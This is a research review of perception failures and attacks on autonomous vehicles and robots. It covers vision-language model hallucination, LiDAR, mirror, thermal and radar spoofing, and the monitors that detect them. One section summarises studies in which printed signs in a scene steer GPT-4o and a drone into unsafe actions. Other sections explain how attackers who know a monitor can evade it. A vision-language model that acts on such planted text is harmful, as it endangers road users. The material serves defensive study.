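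*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) criticised CHAIR for favouring short captions and for depending on how the instruction is worded. Its replacement, POPE, uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" and measures accuracy, precision, recall and F1. According to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025), POPE picks the absent objects for its questions at random, from the most common objects, or from those that often accompany the objects in the photo. The last method tests most directly whether context influences the answer more than the image does. Each photo gets three questions about present objects and three about absent ones, so a model that always answers "yes" has a recall of 100% and an accuracy of 50%.

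POPE counts misses, but only of objects named in its questions. A car could run through a fixed list of such questions at every moment, but the list would have to include any unusual object on the road.

### Tests of newer models

Newer models hallucinate fewer objects in ordinary captions. In *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026) had five open models each describe 2,000 everyday photos. In the captions of LLaVA-1.5, an older model, 28.2% of the objects reported as present were absent from the photos. The figure for the four newer models was 5.7% to 8.9%.

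They also found that CHAIR overcounts hallucinations. If a caption mentions "a bench for people to sit on" and the photo shows no people, CHAIR counts the people as hallucinated, even though the phrase doesn't imply that anyone is there. Such mentions made up 28–37% of the hallucinations CHAIR counted for the newer models, but only about 2% for LLaVA-1.5. The percentages in the previous paragraph exclude them.

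In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also measured misses. They generated 124 scenes, each with an out-of-place object, and edited out an object one would expect there. They then asked models whether each object was present. Some questions included a misleading statement, such as that the user was certain the object was absent.

| Model | Present objects missed | Absent objects reported |
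|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 62.5% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 39.9% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.5% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.0% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.5% | 19.4% |

The last column is calculated from the published precision, recall and share of "yes" answers. For every model except LLaVA, those figures are consistent only if the model answered nine questions per scene instead of the planned ten, so small differences between models mean little. Still, Gemini 3 Flash clearly missed fewer objects than GPT-5.2 and hallucinated more, much like a detector with a lower threshold.

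These rates don't apply to everyday photos, because Wang and colleagues chose both the objects and the wording to provoke errors. But even with a neutral question and close-ups of the object, the last three models in the table missed it in 7% to 13% of cases, so misleading wording and cluttered scenes don't explain all the misses.

Expectations are strongest for the parts of a familiar object, such as the engines of an aeroplane. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) edited one such part out of each of 118 photos and asked ten models whether it was visible. The models correctly reported the part in 93% to 98% of the original photos, but correctly reported that it was not visible in only 44% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 75% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) of the edited ones. More reasoning time did not help GPT-5.2. With 118 photos, each percentage is uncertain by about eight or nine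 points, but the drop is far larger. This error matters most for inspection, where a drone might be looking for a missing part.

### Street scenes and thermal images

In *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026) showed three models 1,000 daytime driving images from nuScenes and asked them to list the road users on the road and the traffic lights with their colours. Two people drew up the correct lists.

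| | LLaVA | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated objects | 1,418 | 154 | 252 |
| Missed objects | 2,862 | 2,123 | 1,591 |
| Images with a perfect list | 7.8% | 22.9% | 28.7% |

All three models missed more objects than they hallucinated, and GPT-4.5 missed about six times as many as it hallucinated. This may be partly because the models were instructed to leave out anything not clearly visible. A traffic light reported in the wrong colour also probably counts as both a miss and a hallucination. The models are now old. The study compared them only with each other, so it can't show whether an ordinary detector would have done better on the same images.

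A thermal camera can detect a pedestrian in the dark, but the model still has to interpret the image. *ThermEval* (Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on tasks that included counting people in thermal road scenes and reading temperatures. Most could tell a thermal image from an ordinary one. But when asked for a temperature, models often gave normal body temperature or the same number each time, again giving the expected answer instead of the measured one. It is unclear how much extra training helps, because the paper's abstract calls the gains marginal while its introduction describes near-human performance on several tasks. *RGB-Th-Bench* (2025) tested 19 models on pairs of ordinary and thermal images, and even the strongest struggled.

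### Asking five times

One way to look for hallucinations without ground truth is to repeat the question, since an invented detail may change from one answer to the next. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues tested this on their street images:

1. LLaVA lists the objects in the same image five times.
2. GPT-4o compares the first list with each of the other four and judges whether that list supports it.
3. The software accepts the first list if more than half of these judgements are positive, and otherwise flags it.

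In the first of two runs, the check flagged 305 of 310 faulty answers but also 633 of 690 correct ones. With 98% recall and a 92% false-alarm rate, it did hardly better than flagging everything. This is probably because the answers were lists of objects, so two answers could disagree if one counted four cars and the other five. The test must also have used a loose standard of correctness, perhaps one that ignored missed objects, because only 7.8% of LLaVA's lists were perfect in the main experiment.

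Each response took about six seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 83 m. Faster hardware would shorten the wait, but the check would still miss a cyclist that all five lists omit.

### Signals inside the model

Kogilathota and colleagues tried to predict hallucinations before a model produces its first word. They ran eight models on 10,000 questions about images, and another language model judged which answers contained a hallucination. They trained small networks, called probes, to predict that judgement from the models' internal values. Probes that used only the vision encoder's output had an average AUROC of 0.69. Probes that used the language model's last layer, after it had processed the image and the question, reached about 0.90 to 0.93 for seven of the models and 0.61 for the eighth.

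Some of that success may come from recognising hard questions. The 10,000 questions came from six benchmarks, including one of deliberately misleading questions and one of mathematics problems, so a probe could score well by learning which kinds of question usually go wrong. Hsu and colleagues removed this clue by giving every image the same instruction. When the cut-off was set so that the HALP probe wrongly flagged 10% of correctly reported objects, it caught only 14% to 23% of the hallucinated ones. HALP was at a disadvantage in this test because it gives every object in a caption the same score.

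Hsu and colleagues also tested probes that score each object separately. At the same cut-off, four of these caught 53% to 77% of the hallucinated objects in the newer models' captions. A fifth, which used a text-only language model without the image, caught 50% to 68%. Much of the signal therefore comes from the caption's wording and the object's position in the caption, since hallucinations tend to come late in a long description. A driving system that outputs only a list of objects would provide fewer of these clues.

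*Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* uses a verifier to correct a caption while the model is generating it. When the verifier rates a newly named object as high-risk, the software goes back, blocks that word and its synonyms, and lets the model continue. This reduced the CHAIR score on one benchmark by 43.6% while keeping 99.6% of the correctly named objects. But the verifier acts only when the model names something, so it can't add an object the model failed to mention, such as a pedestrian.

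### A second opinion from a detector

An ordinary object detector can independently check a vision-language model's answer. Software extracts the objects mentioned in the answer, uses the detector to search the image for each one, and flags those it can't find. It can also look for detected objects that the answer doesn't mention, which the model may have missed.

Guo and colleagues simulated a detector that never reported the removed part and added its finding to the question given to the vision-language models. Across the ten models, the share of correct answers changed by between −4 and +17 percentage points. When the models received the finding after their first answer and had to answer again, Qwen 3.5 Plus rose from 48% to 74% correct, but several others barely changed. The simulated finding had a low confidence, which was some reason to discount it. A monitor can still raise an alarm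 whenever the model and the detector disagree.

Finding a good enough detector is harder. Guo and colleagues tried two detectors that search for any object named in words. YOLOE reported almost none of the removed parts, but even at a threshold of 0.01 it found only about 70% of the parts in the original photos. When they lowered the threshold of OWLv2 to find more real parts, it began to confuse similar ones, such as two different holes in a drinking fountain. As a monitor, either detector would raise false alarms about real parts or accept some missing ones. Cars and pedestrians are easier to detect because detectors are trained on many examples of them, but a detector that also misses the half-hidden pedestrian will not flag the faulty answer.

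### When a sign changes the decision

Vision-language models can read text in a scene, and Burbano and colleagues showed that this text can act as an instruction. They placed printed signs in view of a small robotic vehicle while another vehicle blocked its path. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly directed it to go ahead in about 4% of cases. This rose to 88% with a sign on the other vehicle and 93% with a sign beside the route. For InternVL, an open model, the error rate rose from 17% to 54% with a sign on the other vehicle and 42% with one beside the route. In a simulated emergency landing, a sign diverted a drone to a cluttered roof in 92% of runs. Without the sign, the drone always chose a clear roof.

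A model could recognise the danger and still choose an unsafe action. In one DriveLM example, the system identified the pedestrians, vehicles and traffic signals but changed its decision from braking to turning left, where people were crossing. On the robotic vehicle, GPT-4o described the obstacle, noted that moving forward could cause a collision, and gave the order to proceed. These explanations are generated text and may not reveal what determined the decision, but they show that the output still mentioned the objects.

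A monitor that checks only for false and missing objects would find nothing wrong there. The pedestrians are on the list, and the sign is a real object. LiDAR would confirm both, and neither would vanish or jump between frames. The error arises after the model has identified the objects, when it chooses an action that doesn't fit them.

Catching this error requires comparing the list with the action. A simple rule could forbid the vehicle to move forward while an obstacle is within its stopping distance, regardless of any sign. That rule would have stopped the robotic vehicle. It would not help CloudTrack, which accepted a civilian car as a police car after Burbano and colleagues added lettering to it, because following the wrong car doesn't break a collision rule. Ignoring all text isn't a solution either, because a driverless car has to obey real road signs.

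## How can an attacker deceive the sensors?

The signs that misled GPT-4o and DriveLM changed a decision while the list of objects stayed correct. Other attacks corrupt the list. An attacker can make the system report an object that isn't there, miss a real one, misjudge the position of an object or of the vehicle itself, or lose a sensor's data altogether. Most attackers either interfere with the signal the sensor receives or change the scene in front of it.

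| Effect | Example through the signal | Example through the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Invent an object | laser pulses that imitate echoes | a mirror that creates a phantom car |
| Hide an object | laser pulses that drown out real echoes | a printed patch on a pedestrian |
| Move an object or the vehicle | false satellite-navigation signals | a repeated pattern that misleads a stereo camera |
| Blind the sensor | light that saturates a LiDAR's receiver | a heat source that washes out a thermal image |

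An attacker can also target the neural network. *MOBA* (2025) describes an attack that alters a small part of a LiDAR detector's training data so that the detector learns to make an error whenever it scans a particular material. To trigger the error on the road, the attacker then needs only an object with that material. But they must first have access to the training data, which someone at the roadside normally doesn't have.

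*SoK*, a 2022 survey of attacks on robotic vehicles, reports that an attacker can give a LiDAR the same false points with a laser, a specially shaped object or a carefully placed object. A defence that recognises foreign laser light would stop only the laser attack.

### From false points to hidden cars

A LiDAR treats light of the right wavelength as an echo if it arrives at a plausible time, and computes the distance from the delay:

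distance = speed of light × delay / 2.

A false echo with an extra delay of 100 nanoseconds therefore produces a point 15 m too far away.

In 2015 Petit and colleagues recorded a LiDAR's pulses and sent them back to it from 1 m away. This method can't place an object closer to the car than the attacker, because the copied pulse arrives late. Later teams synchronised their pulses with the LiDAR's scan, which requires knowing where the sensor will measure next.

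The false points also have to look like an object to the detector. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) reports that researchers found this difficult in 2019, but then claimed a success rate of 75%. Their method took the detector into account and could make Baidu's Apollo software detect a false obstacle 2 to 8 m ahead, according to *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021). The researchers simulated the effects on driving. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) gives the same limit of 200 injected points as the Shadow-Catcher tests.

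Equipment then improved enough to inject thousands of points, as *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes, and researchers began to hide real objects. One method replaces an object's echoes with false ones at distances that the software ignores. Another, called high-frequency removal, sends so many pulses that the real echoes are lost among them. It needs no synchronisation, and in 2024 it made a detector miss five cars. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) explains that this method saturates the receiver and leaves almost random noise, so software cannot recover the scene from the points alone.

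Attackers can also disrupt a LiDAR with signals other than laser light. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) reports that electromagnetic interference can enter the receiving circuit, the internal monitoring sensors and the parts that steer the beam, and make the device malfunction.

### What newer LiDARs changed

Many newer LiDARs randomise the timing of their pulses, which defeats synchronised attacks because the attacker can't predict the next measurement. Some also use pulse fingerprinting, which tests whether an echo came from the sensor's own pulse, apparently by checking the interval between two pulses. Manufacturers introduced fingerprinting to stop nearby LiDARs from interfering with each other, but it also greatly weakened high-frequency removal attacks.

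*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of the spoofing attack that sends pulses only while the LiDAR scans the target area. On three commercial LiDARs, it removed more than 96% of the points in an area 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high. A more complex fingerprint in the LiDAR's pulses would be harder to imitate, but it would either require more laser power, which could endanger people's eyes, or shorten the sensor's range.

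The number of points removed depends on the width of the target area, which *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of simulated LiDAR attacks, varies from 10 to 60 degrees. An object fills more of the sensor's view as the vehicle approaches it. A car 1.8 m wide covers about 5 degrees at 20 m and 20 degrees at 5 m, so a success rate measured at one distance may not apply at another.

### Tests on moving vehicles

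Sato and colleagues found no earlier physical LiDAR attack that had worked from more than 15 m away or on a vehicle moving towards or past the attacker faster than 5 km/h. They built a roadside device that could aim at a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h from 110 m away. High-frequency removal succeeded at least 96% of the time until the vehicle was 20 m away, and the newer version succeeded every time until it was 40 m away. The team could also inject more than 1,000 false points at this speed.

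With a reaction time of one second, the stopping formula used earlier gives a stopping distance of about 36 m at 60 km/h on dry asphalt. A car that detected the obstacle again at 40 m would just be able to stop, but at 20 m it would be too late. On wet asphalt it would need more than 40 m, so even the newer attack could last long enough to cause a collision.

Driving software did not control the car in those tests. In a separate test, a vehicle operated by Autoware, an open-source driving system, failed to detect an SUV-sized mock car and drove into it. Sato and colleagues ran this test at night on a private road, with speed limited to 5 km/h to avoid damage. They also assumed a straight, flat road and a known LiDAR height, conditions an attacker would not always have.

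A LiDAR attack can succeed without causing a crash. According to the 2025 survey *SoK*, hiding an object leads to a collision only if the LiDAR dominates sensor fusion and the attack continues with little interruption while the object is close.

Hiding an object may require less interference than these tests used. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) divided the LiDAR's view into wedges 1 degree wide and measured which ones a detector relied on most. Disturbing only those wedges lowered the detector's recall by more than 15 percentage points, with 25–50% fewer wedges disturbed than in the comparison attack. This suggests that detectors base much of their decision on a small part of each object. But all the attacks, including the study's versions of earlier laser attacks, were digital changes to recorded data from KITTI and nuScenes, so the study doesn't show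 that a laser could disturb the chosen wedges accurately on a moving car.

### A mirror instead of a laser

An attacker can create the same kinds of error with a mirror and no electronics. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used ordinary flat mirrors to redirect a vehicle's own laser pulses. The reflected object appeared behind the mirror, as it does in accidental reflections.

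The team tested this on a Kia Soul controlled by Autoware, at 8 km/h in a car park. The system detected an unknown object when the mirror was small and a car when it was larger, with a confidence of 65% and then 74% as the size increased. The planner stopped the vehicle in every successful attack. Depending on the mirror's position, the phantom appeared well before a turn or only a few metres ahead, where it caused an abrupt emergency stop.

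In another test, a mirror hid a traffic cone 4 m in front of the LiDAR. The cone disappeared from the point cloud at every mirror angle tested. The reflected pulses hit the ground elsewhere and produced points that looked like ordinary road, so Autoware's occupancy grid marked the cone's position as free. A check for missing data would therefore have found no gap. The system also missed the mirror itself, which stood between the vehicle and the cone.

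The vehicle was stationary during the cone test, so the experiment didn't show whether the cone would stay hidden as a car approached. Yahia and colleagues also report a rear-end collision after a phantom made the leading car brake from about 25 km/h, but only in a simulator. The collision happened partly because the simulated car behind reacted too late. The real tests show that a mirror can stop a self-driving vehicle at low speed.

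### Moving the vehicle on its own map

Some attacks make a vehicle misjudge its own position. Many robots and driverless cars estimate how far they have moved by aligning each LiDAR scan with earlier ones, a process called scan matching. If a wall is 20 m ahead in one scan and 19 m ahead in the next, the software infers that the vehicle has moved 1 m forward. An attacker who adds a moving false wall to the scans can therefore make the software infer movement that never happened.

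*SLAMSpoof* (2025) claims the first real-world attack of this kind on a LiDAR robot travelling a long distance. Earlier attacks worked mainly in places with few distinctive shapes, because buildings and corners give the software many correct points to match. In *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), Nagata, Koide and colleagues tried to overcome this limitation by changing the shape and movement of the false wall.

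The researchers simulated attacks from 100 places along each of three routes and counted an attack as successful if the position error reached 3 m. Across three localisation programs, a stationary false wall succeeded in an average of 22.8% of cases and a moving one in 87.2%. An earlier analysis they cite found that much smaller errors, 0.29 m on an ordinary road and 0.74 m on a motorway, could be enough to take a car out of its lane.

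In a real indoor test, the moving wall attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against all three programs. The team used a small sensor rig like a mobile robot's, not a car. They ran each program 100 times on each recording, with different random starting values, so the results show that the software failed consistently on that recording, not that 100 separate attacks succeeded. The LiDAR was an older model with a predictable scan, and Nagata and colleagues say their attack may be less effective against newer LiDARs with random timing or pulse fingerprints.

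### Heat that hides people and creates obstacles

Companies including Zoox and Nuro use thermal cameras, which measure the heat that objects give off. In early attacks on these cameras, a person changed their appearance. In *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021) had a person carry a board with small bulbs. This reduced a detector's average precision (AP) by 34.48% in recorded videos. A blank board of the same size reduced it by 14.91%, so much of the effect came from covering part of the person.

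In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead studied how a hot object elsewhere in view corrupts the image before it reaches the detector. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026) points out that this kind of attack requires more knowledge of the camera than a worn pattern does, but less control over the scene.

One weakness is the conversion of a wide range of temperatures into 256 levels of brightness. In its simplest form, the conversion is

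brightness = 255 × (T − Tmin) / (Tmax − Tmin),

where *T* is an object's temperature and the other two values are the lowest and highest in the image. Suppose the background is at 20 °C, a pedestrian at 32 °C and the hottest object at 35 °C. The pedestrian gets a brightness of 204. If an exhaust pipe at 200 °C comes into view, the pedestrian's brightness falls to 17, close to the background's 0. Thermal cameras normally use a more complex conversion that preserves contrast, but it can behave like the simple one when temperatures vary widely. At one setting within the usual range, the team found the conditions for this in 19%, 35% and 61% of the images in three datasets, without any attack.

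Another weakness is the camera's regular correction for sensor drift. If a hot object is in view while the camera calculates the correction, its imprint can remain in the image for minutes after the object has gone. The third weakness is the lens, which can reflect heat onto the opposite side of the image in the shape of its source. In both cases a detector may report a person who isn't there.

The team tested the contrast and correction weaknesses with cameras on a car driving at 40 km/h. The ranges cover three detectors.

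| Camera | Real pedestrian missed | False pedestrian reported |
|---|---|---|
| InfiRay T2S | 93–100% | at least 91.8% |
| FLIR Boson | 100% | at least 55.1% |
| FPV XK-C130 | 43–78% | at least 83.6% |

In the night-time tests, the detectors found a crossing pedestrian at least 96% of the time without the heat source. But Bhupathiraju and colleagues set the FLIR camera in those tests to imitate a scene with widely varying temperatures, so the 100% result doesn't show how often a lamp would hide someone in ordinary traffic. To create the false pedestrians, they had to keep the heat source within a few metres of the camera beforehand. They tested lens reflections on a moving ground robot only at 2.5 km/h, where the three detectors reported a false person in 24%, 28% and 76% of cases. All these tests measured what a detector reported, not whether driving software would brake.

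Combining thermal and ordinary images did not reliably prevent deception. In tests on recorded images, researchers added the effects of heat to the thermal images and left the ordinary ones unchanged. The mean average precision (mAP) for pedestrians fell by 0.80 in one fusion network and by 0.31 in another. Artificial lens reflections made the two networks detect people who weren't there in up to 91.1% and 98.0% of cases, respectively.

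Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose a change to the image processing for each weakness. The software ignores extreme heat peaks when it sets the contrast, pauses the drift correction for pixels whose correction keeps rising, and darkens the area opposite a very hot spot, where a lens reflection would appear. With the contrast change, a detector found a stationary pedestrian beside the lamp in 96.3% of images at 20 m and in all images at 5 and 10 m. Darkening the opposite area removed every reflection in the team's tests. It might also darken a real person standing opposite an exhaust pipe in the image, but the reported results don't cover that case.

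### Ordinary cameras and radar

A printed pattern can hide a person from a detector that uses an ordinary camera. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) credits Thys and colleagues with showing that a patch worn by or attached to a person can suppress the detector's response. The camera records the scene correctly and the error arises in the network, so someone looking at the image would still recognise the person. The demonstration did not involve a driverless car.

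Sound can also blur a camera's images. Bhupathiraju and colleagues cite work by Ji and colleagues, who used sound to make a camera's image stabilisation compensate for movement that wasn't happening.

In 2024, Hunt and colleagues presented MadRadar, a working prototype that estimates how another radar transmits and then sends signals that add false objects, hide real ones or shift their positions. Earlier radar attacks had mostly added objects and assumed that the attacker already knew the radar's configuration. This matters for sensor fusion because radar otherwise provides an independent check on cameras and LiDAR in darkness or fog.

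### Interference outside laboratories

Satellite navigation has the clearest record of interference in everyday operation. Its signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing). In 2017, receivers on ships in the Black Sea showed the ships at an airport. In April 2024, Finnair suspended flights to Tartu, Estonia, for a month after GPS interference prevented two of its aircraft from landing there.

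These incidents affected ships and aircraft, so they don't show how a driverless car would respond. A car can check a satellite position against its wheel sensors and LiDAR map, but a false position that passes those checks could make it look for lanes and traffic lights in the wrong places. The false position would not directly add a pedestrian to the car's list of detected objects or remove one.

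People have also disabled driverless cars without deceiving any sensor. In San Francisco in 2023, protesters put traffic cones on the bonnets of robotaxis, which then stopped. The cones were real obstacles, so a monitor for false detections would have had no error to report.

The publicly known attacks on vehicles' LiDAR, radar and thermal cameras are researchers' experiments. The lack of confirmed cases in traffic is a reason to doubt that such attacks are common, but they could be hard to recognise. A laser leaves no trace at the scene, and a crash report that records only a missed object wouldn't show whether an attack or an ordinary detector error caused the miss. To tell them apart, investigators would need the raw sensor data from before the crash, and possibly details of each pulse that many commercial LiDARs don't provide.

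## Do monitors catch attacks on sensors?

The argument for using monitors against attackers is that, by checking the result of an attack, a monitor could catch it without knowing the method, even if nobody has tried that attack before. An attacker can use a laser, a mirror or a printed patch, and a defence against one of these may not work against the others. But attacks on object detection have similar results: a false object, a missing object or an object in the wrong place.

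A monitor can't directly check whether an object is real, so it can only test for a property that real objects normally have, such as a shadow or consistent movement. A false object may also have that property, depending on how the attacker made it.

Some attacks also leave the object list unchanged. A false wall, for example, can shift a vehicle's estimated position on its map. Nagata and colleagues point out that most LiDAR defences protect object detection, not localisation. They propose a defence for localisation that works with ordinary commercial LiDARs.

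### LiDAR points without a history

A car that is 20 m ahead now was somewhere nearby a tenth of a second ago. Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *ADoPT*, used this to detect false objects that a laser adds to a single LiDAR frame. Their monitor works on the raw points, so errors in the detector's boxes don't affect it:

1. It takes the previous ten frames, which cover about one second.
2. It estimates how each point moved and shifts the old points to where they should be now.
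3. It merges them with the new frame and groups nearby points into clusters.
4. It discards every cluster that contains an old point, because something was already there.
5. It treats the remaining clusters, which have no history, as signs of a false object.

For the second step, the software fits a small neural network to each pair of frames by minimising

Chamfer distance + 2 × coherence penalty.

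The Chamfer distance adds up the squared distances between each point and its nearest neighbour in the other frame. Used alone, it can pull old points towards the false object, making the object appear to have existed in earlier frames. The coherence penalty reduces this problem by making points in the same cluster move together.

Cho and colleagues digitally added false objects to nuScenes recordings, with up to 200 points in dense objects and up to 64 in sparse ones. They compared ADoPT with two earlier monitors. CARLO checks whether laser pulses have passed through the space that a reported object should block. 3D-TC2, from *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021), predicts where objects should be and compares those predictions with the detector's boxes. Results are percentages of frames.

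| Result | CARLO | 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 3D-TC2 with SECOND | ADoPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, dense setting | 47.2 | 20.7 | 19.6 | 4.5 |
| Dense car caught | 48.0 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Dense cyclist caught | 49.4 | 95.0 | 45.8 | 98.3 |
| Dense pedestrian caught | 48.0 | 56.9 | 47.5 | 95.2 |
| False alarms, sparse setting | 47.9 | 16.6 | 16.3 | 9.3 |
| Sparse car caught | 54.4 | 53.5 | 84.2 | 85.4 |

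The detectors PointPillars and SECOND supplied the boxes. ADoPT's main advantages are fewer false alarms and better detection of small false objects, for which detectors often draw poor boxes. CARLO did barely better than flagging frames at random.

The false-alarm rates are still high for driving. At ten frames per second, a 4.5% rate means about one false alarm every two seconds. The team also chose different cluster settings for dense and sparse attacks. No one would know in advance which kind a car will face, and running both settings would flag between 9.3% and 13.8% of clean frames.

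ADoPT took 2.1 seconds to reach a decision, enough time for a car at 50 km/h to travel 29 m. A faster version took 0.7 seconds and kept about 87% of the accuracy. Most misses occurred when the false points touched a real object and the software grouped the two together. Cho and colleagues consider these misses less harmful because the car has to avoid the real object anyway.

A bigger limitation is that the tests covered only false objects that appear in a single frame. A false object that persists soon acquires a history, and the attacks in *ATLAS* last 3.2 seconds. Cho and colleagues suggest deleting false points as soon as the monitor finds them, so that they never enter the history. But the monitor has a delay of 2.1 seconds, so about 20 more frames would arrive before it had checked the first.

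### A phantom with a history

ADoPT's test flags objects that lack a history in earlier frames, so it can't recognise a mirror phantom, which is the reflection of a real object and moves smoothly from frame to frame. Bouferroum and colleagues applied the test to 191 phantoms in recordings of a real mirror, and it flagged none. They used their own simplified version of ADoPT, with perfect knowledge of how objects moved, so the original program might have flagged a few. CARLO's test also flagged none when the box fitted the phantom tightly, and the shadow test from Shadow-Catcher could not separate phantoms from real vehicles.

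MirrorGuard, the team's own defence, instead looks for evidence of a mirror. On the nine recordings, 98.3% of the points it removed belonged to the phantom or to other reflections, and it began removing points no later than one scan after the phantom appeared. In simulated drives, Autoware stopped for the phantom in all 20 attack runs without MirrorGuard and in none of the 20 with it.

The software needs several scans to confirm a reflection, so it holds back points in the direction of a suspected mirror. Those points reach the driving software 0.73 seconds after the scan, compared with 0.13 seconds for the rest. The delay affected only 4.9% of a scan on average, but a real pedestrian in that direction would also appear late, and a car at 30 km/h travels 6 m in 0.73 seconds.

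MirrorGuard took 59 milliseconds to process each scan on an ordinary processor. It removed nothing in 27 simulated drives without an attack, and nothing from the road ahead in two public city recordings. The recordings contain only 459 scans, less than a minute of driving at ten scans per second, so they provide little information about rare false alarms.

The real attack recordings were also made at low speed, about 8 km/h. In simulation, MirrorGuard worked at 20 and 30 km/h. At 35 km/h, it missed the phantom in one of five drives at each of two mirror angles, because the phantom appeared in only three scans and the software needs four.

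### Patches in camera images

A camera records a printed patch correctly and the error occurs in the neural network, so checking shadows or LiDAR histories doesn't help. A monitor can look for such an attack by altering the image slightly and running the network again. Compressing the image, for example, can disrupt a pattern designed to mislead the network, while a real stop sign should still be recognisable.

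Kantaros and colleagues (2021), whose method appears in the survey by Schotschneider and colleagues, compare the network's class probabilities before and after such a change. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where pᵢ is the original probability of class *i* and qᵢ the probability after the change. Suppose a network gives a real stop sign a probability of 0.95 for "stop" and 0.05 for "speed limit", and compression changes these to 0.93 and 0.07. D is then 0.003. If stickers make the network answer "speed limit" with 0.90 and "stop" with 0.10, and compression changes this to 0.30 and 0.70, D is 0.79. A cut-off between the two values would flag only the sign with stickers.

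The method covers both physical and digital attacks, but the network has to process every image twice. The method also compares the network's class probabilities for an object it has been given, so if a patch makes a detector miss a pedestrian completely, there may be nothing to compare.

### What a proof can cover

*DetectorGuard* (2021), by Chong Xiang and Prateek Mittal, presents a defense, with a proof, against patches that hide objects from a camera detector. An ordinary detector draws boxes around the objects it finds. A second network examines small areas of the image separately and estimates whether each belongs to an object. If it responds strongly where the detector has no box, the system raises an alarm.

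The proof depends on the small areas, because a patch can only affect the areas it overlaps. If the patch is *p* pixels wide, each area is *r* pixels wide and neighbouring areas start *s* pixels apart, the patch overlaps at most

⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

areas in each direction, where the brackets mean rounding up. With a patch of 32 pixels, areas of 17 pixels and steps of 8 pixels, that is 6 in each direction, or 36 in total.

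As a simplified example, suppose each area has a score from 0 to 1, and the monitor recognises an object when the scores around it add up to more than 15. If a pedestrian's scores total 60 without a patch, the worst possible patch can reduce 36 of them from 1 to 0, which leaves at least 24. The monitor still recognises the pedestrian, whatever pattern the attacker prints and wherever they attach it. A smaller pedestrian with a total of 45 might drop to 9, so the proof doesn't cover them.

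The patch proof covers every patch within its limits, so knowing how the monitor works doesn't help an attacker. An attacker can, however, break a conformal guarantee by choosing the frame.

In tests on two general photo collections and the KITTI driving dataset, DetectorGuard reduced performance on unaltered images by less than 1%. But its proof of robustness covered only some of the objects. ObjectSeeker, a later defence from the same laboratory, certified roughly two to six times as many objects, which implies that DetectorGuard covered fewer than half.

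The proof also assumes a maximum patch size, and it doesn't cover blur across the whole image or attacks that add a false object. Developers can calculate which objects it covers in labelled images, but a car has no way to check whether it covers a particular hidden pedestrian. The proof guarantees only a detection or an alarm, so the planner may not receive the pedestrian's location, and an attacker may even be trying to trigger the alarm.

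### When the attacker knows the monitor

Most published detection rates come from a fixed set of attacks that the researchers created without considering the monitor. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of them. An attacker with a copy of the monitor can try different versions of an attack in advance and use one that passes. If each version has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 60 passes is

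1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

The monitor's detection rate hasn't changed, but it no longer describes the attack that the car will meet.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner defeated ten published methods for detecting manipulated images. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen newer defences, even though the developers had already tried to test them against attackers who knew how the defences worked. These were digital attacks on image classifiers, and an attacker using a printed pattern or a laser on a moving target has less control. Still, the results are a good reason to distrust a monitor that only its own developers have tried to defeat.

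ADoPT's evaluation doesn't include an informed attacker. Its predecessor, 3D-TC2, assumed an attacker with full knowledge of both the detector and the monitor, but that assumption is useful only if the test attacks use that knowledge.

Bouferroum and colleagues tested MirrorGuard against attackers who knew all of its settings. Under one attack, MirrorGuard removed 81.6% of phantom points in simulation, down from 98.7%, and 89.3% in altered versions of the real recordings, down from 96.3%. The car still didn't stop in any of ten simulated drives. In another test, the attacker tried to make MirrorGuard delete real objects. MirrorGuard removed at most 7.2% of a pedestrian's points and 1.2% of a car's.

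The results are encouraging, but the same team designed both the defence and the attacks, and no independent group has reported trying to break the defence. The team also made no new physical recordings for these tests.

A fixed test can be too narrow to catch even an attack that doesn't anticipate the monitor. Bouferroum and colleagues trained five machine-learning models, four of them neural networks, to recognise mirror phantoms. LMNet, which found the most, recognised 98.4% of the phantom points when its training data included the same mirror angle, but only 50.0% when the angle was outside the range in the training data. MirrorGuard, which uses the geometry of reflection instead of a trained network, removed 96.6% in the same comparison.

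### Limits that knowledge can't remove

An attacker who knows exactly how MirrorGuard works still can't make light travel through an opaque mirror. An attacker also can't work out when a LiDAR's next pulse will come just from knowing that the pulse timing is randomised.

A learned monitor such as TRIM has no comparable protection. Its alarm depends on how a network responds to certain numbers, so an attacker with a copy of the monitor can search for inputs that don't trigger it. The sensor and the scene still make those inputs hard to create on a real street, but the monitor adds little to that difficulty.

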